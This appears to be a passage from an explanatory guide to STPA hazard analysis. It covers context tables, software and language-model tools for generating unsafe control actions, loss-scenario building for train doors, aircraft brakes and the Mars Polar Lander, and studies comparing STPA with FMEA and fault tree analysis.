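Thomas distinguishes two ways to fail this check. Two safety goals conflict if giving and withholding the command cause different hazards, but the design has a fundamental flaw if both cause the same hazard. All seven problem rows for the steam valve seem to be the second, more serious kind, since the reactor can overheat whether the valve is open or closed. Software could pick the lesser hazard if someone had ranked the hazards, but Thomas thinks changing the design is usually better.

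The train-door tables pass the check, even though Thomas uses the moving train with an emergency to introduce the idea of a conflict. The check relies on the judgements people put into the tables, and he marked keeping the doors shut as safe in that context, so the program finds no contradiction.

Safety requirements alone would permit a train whose doors never open at an ordinary stop. Thomas therefore suggests making similar tables for what the system is supposed to achieve. A program can then look for contexts in which a command is needed for the system's purpose but would cause a hazard.

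### Keeping the tables manageable

The number of rows in a context table is the product of the numbers of values its variables can take. With $n$ two-valued variables, the table has $2^n$ rows, so each new two-valued variable doubles its size, and each command needs its own tables. An analysis can also produce many UCAs. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) reports 318 from an analysis of electric air taxis, and proposes using expert judgement and simulation to decide which deserve attention first.

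Thomas suggests several ways to reduce the work, the simplest of which is abstraction. His train table has one column for emergencies instead of separate columns for fire, smoke and toxic gas, because for controlling the doors it only matters whether people have to get out. Similarly, speed can take infinitely many values, but "stopped" and "moving" are enough here. The values must still cover every possibility. For a door, they must include "partly open" as well as "open" and "closed".

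For larger tables, analysts can write rules for software to apply. One rule for the steam valve is that closing it while the other cooling is inadequate risks overheating the reactor. The software can apply that rule to rows 9 to 16, then report any rows that no rule covers and any rules that contradict each other. Thomas says that a few rules have been enough to fill tables with hundreds of rows. *Context Tables in the System-Theoretic Process Analysis Domain Specific Language* (Kreiß, 2022) describes adding such rules to a free STPA editor, which updates the table as soon as the user finishes a rule. Kreiß calls the result almost fully automatic, but the user still makes the safety judgements when writing the rules. Petzold and von Hanxleden's tool PASTA also supports context tables and lets the analyst judge each row for duration as well as timing.

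The most ambitious remedy is to generate detailed tables from simple ones. The analyst specifies how sensor readings determine each high-level variable, and software substitutes the readings into the table. For the train doors, the resulting table has ten columns, including three speed sensors and two platform sensors. Even with two values per column, it has 1,024 rows, too many to review, but the software can reduce them to a short set of equivalent requirements.

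The detailed table can reveal problems that the simple one does not show. In Thomas's example, the train counts as moving if even one of its three speed sensors detects motion, and keeping the doors shut while the train counts as moving is considered safe even when another sensor detects toxic gas. A single faulty speed sensor could therefore trap passengers with toxic gas on a stopped train.

None of these remedies adds a variable that nobody thought of. If the steam valve analysts had left out the other cooling systems, their table would have had eight rows, all properly filled in, and would not have shown the conflict. Thomas replies that every method depends on someone identifying the dangerous contexts, and that it is better to identify them explicitly.

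### Generating UCAs with software and language models

Researchers have recently tried to automate more of the work, for example by using software to check the combinations against a formal model of the system. *FASR*, a 2026 tool, identifies UCAs from such a model with robustness analysis, which calculates how far behaviour can deviate before the system becomes unsafe. This could remove much of the manual assessment, but only for systems that someone has already modelled.

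Other researchers use language models, which can work from a written description. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, tested four models on 100 patents. When asked for all the safety concerns in a patent, the models gave about four on average. They then had the models list the sensors, controllers and actuators, and used a program loop to combine these with the possible unsafe actions. The average rose to about 111 cases per patent, but these are combinations, and many may be harmless.

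The loop also depends on the list of components. When Chen and Fleming pooled the answers to four differently worded questions, the models found 92% of the components, but only 17% of the items they listed were correct. Asking further questions to remove the errors raised the share of correct items to 74% but lowered the share of components found to 81%. A missing component removes all of its combinations from the analysis, much as a missing variable does in a context table.

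Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, also use a program for the listing. It creates one slot for each combination of controller, command and UCA type, which a language model must fill with a UCA or an explanation of why none applies. They ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of UCAs per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4, though these counts don't measure whether the UCAs were correct.

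Tetteh and colleagues call their method complete by construction, but this only means that the model can't skip a type. The program doesn't list contexts, and each slot holds one UCA, whereas the train-door tables produced three for "provided" alone. In one run, eight of the model's answers were cut off and the program recorded them as "not applicable". It logged the fault, but a reader who saw only the finished table could think the model had judged the commands safe.

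Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) did check correctness in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They gave GPT-4o the control structure for the Handbook's aircraft brakes, a list of losses and hazards, and some sample UCAs, and asked for 50 more. Reviewers familiar with STPA rated 39 as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless, and 5 as incorrect. Earlier studies they cite found that about half or fewer of such outputs were correct.

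The test was probably easy, because the Handbook is public and, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge, GPT-4o may have seen it in training. Several of the outputs they print closely resemble the Handbook's own UCAs. Another, "BSCU does not engage Autobrake mode when required", omits the context an engineer would need and is linked to a hazard about aircraft flying too close together.

All three language-model studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may well do better. None of the studies measured how many dangerous contexts the models missed.

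## Tracing the causes, and how STPA's findings compare with those of other methods

By the end of step 3, an analyst knows which commands would be dangerous and when, but not why a controller would give them. In step 4, the analyst works out why an unsafe control action would occur and why a safe command might not take effect. Each explanation is a loss scenario. The analyst now adds sensors and actuators to the control structure, because many of the causes lie in them.

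### Why a controller would do the wrong thing

Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for unsafe behaviour by a controller, which they illustrate mostly with the aircraft brakes.

1. The controller fails physically. The BSCU might break down or lose power during the landing roll, so that Autobrake never sends the Brake command (UCA-1).
2. The control algorithm is flawed. Slow processing inside the BSCU, for example, might delay the command for too long (UCA-3).
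3. Another controller sends an unsafe input. The crew might switch the BSCU off before it has finished braking. The analyst should already have this one from step 3, as a UCA of the crew.
4. The process model is inadequate, so the controller acts on a false or incomplete belief.

Human controllers can have flawed algorithms too. In one scenario, the crew sees a warning of a BSCU fault but leaves the unit on because the operating procedures include no instruction to switch it off. An algorithm can be wrong from the start, be implemented badly, or become inadequate as the system around it changes. A common flaw is to assume that earlier commands worked. Autobrake might withhold the Brake command because it has already sent one and assumes the aircraft is slowing down.

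### False beliefs and where they come from

Leveson and Thomas trace flaws in the process model to four sources.

| Source of the false belief | How it can arise |
|---|---|
| The controller receives wrong feedback | Two signals conflict, and the controller trusts the wrong one |
| The controller misreads or ignores correct feedback | It is busy or switched off, or its process model has no place for the information |
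| Feedback arrives late or never | A signal gets lost, and the controller assumes a default value |
| The designers never provided the feedback | No sensor measures what the controller needs to know |

The belief can be about the current state of the process, the past, the future or another controller. Leveson and Thomas treat the tuning of an automatic regulator as a set of beliefs about how the process will respond, so a badly tuned regulator has a flawed process model.

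To build a scenario, the analyst works backwards from the UCA. What belief would make the action look right? What feedback would produce that belief? And what could produce that feedback, given the true state of the aircraft? Leveson and Thomas work through two examples for UCA-1, in which Autobrake doesn't brake during the landing roll. (They label it UCA-2 at this point, but the wording is that of UCA-1.)

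In one example, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working, and the BSCU wrongly registers the aircraft as stopped. Leveson and Thomas classify this as correct feedback that the controller misinterprets. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they use locked wheels on a moving aircraft as an example of a sensor that can't provide the necessary information. Both labels fit, but they lead to different repairs. Designers could make the BSCU ignore brief readings of zero, or they could give it another measure of the aircraft's motion.

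In the other example, the BSCU believes that the aircraft is still in the air because it has received no sign of a touchdown. Leveson and Thomas first print this scenario with a note that it is unfinished, since designers can't prevent a missing signal without knowing why it might be missing. They then add several possible reasons:

- The wheels hydroplane on a wet runway and turn too slowly.
- Filtering delays the wheel speed signal.
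- A landing in a crosswind produces conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground.
- The wheel speed sensors or the air/ground switches fail.

Only the last of these involves a broken part. The wet runway is a realistic concern, because one contributed to another accident described in the Handbook. The aircraft's wheels hydroplaned, the software did not register the landing, and the pilots could not activate the thrust reversers. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

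Analysts who include security also need to ask how an attacker could produce the same feedback, for instance by faking a low wheel speed.

### Reading false beliefs off a context table

Analysts who made context tables in step 3 can derive many of the dangerous beliefs from them. A UCA states the true context, and the tables show the other contexts in which the same behaviour would have been right. The controller holds a dangerous belief when it mistakes the true context for one of these others. Thomas lists such beliefs for the train doors.

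| Unsafe control action | False belief that could cause it |
|---|---|
| Doors not opened at a platform with a person in the doorway | The train is moving; the doorway is clear; the train is not at a platform |
| Doors not opened on a stopped train in an emergency | The train is moving; there is no emergency |
| Doors opened while the train is moving | The train is stopped |
| Doors opened away from a platform with no emergency | The train is at a platform; there is an emergency |
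| Doors opened too late in an emergency | The controller realises too late that the train has stopped or that there is an emergency |

Thomas's list gives the controller's false belief about the moving train as "train is moving". That belief would be true, so "moving" must be a slip for "stopped".

Some false beliefs are much more dangerous than others. If the controller wrongly believes that the train is at a platform, it may open the doors where passengers could fall out. The opposite error keeps the doors shut at a platform, which Thomas says may not cause any of the three hazards. The exception is the first row of the table, where the doors have closed on someone and the controller doesn't reopen them.

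Designers can use this difference to choose safer defaults. Thomas suggests that the controller should assume the train is not at a platform when the signal is missing or corrupt, and that a platform sensor should indicate the same when it fails. These defaults keep the doors shut at an ordinary stop, so designers would still need a way to free a person caught in them.

### When the command is right but the brakes don't respond

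The other question in Step 4 is how hazards can arise without any unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas look for causes in the path that carries the command and in the controlled process itself. In one of their scenarios, the BSCU sends the Brake command on landing, but the brakes don't respond because an earlier command put them into an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU. No part has failed, and the earlier command may have been reasonable when someone gave it. A wiring error or low hydraulic pressure would also keep the brakes from responding.

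Conversely, if a hydraulic valve fails, the brakes may come on during takeoff even though the BSCU has sent no command, which is as dangerous as UCA-2.

A wet runway can also cause hydroplaning, so the aircraft may not slow down even if the BSCU detects the landing and the brakes engage. An analyst who had considered wet runways only as a cause of missing feedback would overlook this.

### Why a list of causes is not a scenario

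According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in step 4 is to list separate causes, such as "wheel speed sensor failure" or "loss of power". They say this reduces STPA to failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method in which analysts take each component in turn, ask how it could fail, and work out the effects.

A list like this doesn't show how causes combine. For example, the BSCU can wrongly register that the aircraft has stopped because the anti-skid function works, the wheel speed does reach zero, and a rule treats zero wheel speed as stopped. None of these would be on a list of faults, and each seems harmless until someone describes a landing in which they occur together.

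### Thomas's four classes of scenario

Step 3 has a fixed form for its results, but for step 4 the Handbook mostly lists things to consider. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that the process for finding UCAs works well but the one for scenarios "feels ad-hoc". He proposes giving scenarios a fixed form too. An earlier version of the tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), already contains the main idea, which he had been trying out on projects since 2016.

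Thomas divides the control loop into four parts and asks how each could turn a good input into an unsafe output. For the Mars Polar Lander, the UCA is that the controller shuts off the engines while the lander is in the air.

| Class | Where the problem lies | Scenario for the lander |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | The touchdown signal correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the controller shuts off the engines |
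| 2 | Feedback | The lander is in the air, but the touchdown signal does not show this |
| 3 | Control path | The controller does not send the shut-off command, but the lander receives one |
| 4 | Controlled process | The engines receive no shut-off command, but they stop anyway |

If the UCA is a missing command, class 3 covers scenarios where the controller sends the command but the process doesn't receive it. In class 4, the process receives the command but doesn't respond. Thomas has a template for each of the 16 combinations of class and UCA type, so software could draft every scenario.

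The analyst looks for solutions to these broad scenarios before adding detail. For class 1, one solution is a rule that the software may shut off the engines only while a landing signal is active. Thomas notes that the real software lacked this rule, so a signal that had already ended could still stop the engines.

For class 2, Thomas starts with the sensor. If it hasn't failed and it indicates a touchdown, it must have detected vibration above some threshold. The analyst can then ask the engineers what else could shake the legs that much in the air, and they might mention the legs unfolding or the parachute opening. Possible solutions include ignoring the sensors until a set point in the descent, filtering out brief signals, or using a sensor that doesn't rely on vibration. The demonstration is persuasive, but Thomas already knew the answer, so it can't show that a team in the 1990s would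 have asked the right question.

The classes also help classify the stopped-aircraft scenario, which fitted two of the Handbook's categories. It seems to belong in class 2, because a wheel speed of zero doesn't show that the aircraft is still rolling.

Thomas says the four classes are already in the Handbook, and its lists of causes do follow the same four parts of the loop. The new elements are the fixed wording and the move from broad scenarios to detailed ones. He reports that the approach produces less repetition and more consistent results but takes longer to teach. He isn't sure whether it takes longer to use.

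He lists 14 applications, mostly MIT theses and workshop talks, and says every one found critical scenarios that had previously been missed. This is encouraging, but analysts who take a second look at a complicated system will often find something new whatever method they use. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much the classes contributed.

### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

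Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim for STPA as a whole. They write that many evaluations have compared it with older methods, including fault tree analysis and a variant of FMEA, and that in all of them STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or no failure. In some cases, they say, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. They also report that STPA took much less time and far fewer resources.

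Their support for this is a footnote that directs readers to presentations at MIT's own STAMP workshops, where people who had poor results with STPA are probably less likely to present. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) summarises a 2014 comparison that also came from STPA's developers, Leveson and colleagues. They applied STPA and the aviation industry's standard safety assessment process to an aircraft's wheel brakes, and STPA found hazards involving software, human factors and operations that the standard process had omitted.

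Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran an experiment at the University of Stuttgart with 21 students who had little experience of safety analysis. They split the students into three groups of seven, and each group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock car brakes, or an aircraft's collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each technique and up to two hours for each analysis. The averages were as follows.

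| Technique | Share of all software safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

(For the types covered, the running text gives 30% for fault tree analysis and 60% for FMEA, which are the medians.)

STPA was more effective than both fault tree analysis (p = 0.001) and FMEA (p = 0.021), and both differences were statistically significant. However, the tests used only nine group reports, three for each technique.

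Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the measure in the first column "recall", which normally means the share of the real requirements that a method finds. Here, it is each technique's share of the requirements that all three reported. The three averages add up to 100%, which can happen only if no two techniques ever found the same requirement, or if the total counts duplicates separately. The second explanation seems much more likely. The column therefore shows that STPA produced the longest lists, but not that it found everything the other techniques found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also don't describe any check on whether the requirements were correct, and they based the requirement types partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

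The experiment contradicts the Handbook on how much time STPA takes, at least for beginners. STPA took 28 minutes longer than fault tree analysis and 22 minutes longer than FMEA, and both differences were significant. The real gap may be larger, because the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have continued. They still reported slightly more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups. An experienced team on a real project might spend very different amounts of time and money, especially if STPA catches a design flaw early enough to avoid expensive changes.

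A later qualitative comparison found that FMEA and STPA delivered similar results. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) studied a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't react. They carried out an FMEA of the system and compared it with an STPA from an earlier study.

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA always finds many more scenarios. One possible reason is that Sulaman and colleagues used a version of FMEA adapted to software. It covered software defects, faulty interfaces, timing and the interaction of hardware with software, including some problems that STPA's supporters say FMEA misses. The result also comes from a single system with only three controllers. STPA's advantage might be greater in a system with more controllers, or with more people making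 decisions.

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) compared STPA with two other methods that also treat accidents as a product of the whole system. It tested whether the same analysts would get the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well their results matched an accepted reference. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. The study did not include fault tree analysis or FMEA, so it doesn't show how STPA ranks against them. But if the same people get noticeably different results on a second attempt, a comparison based on one analysis per method, or on three, may partly reflect chance.
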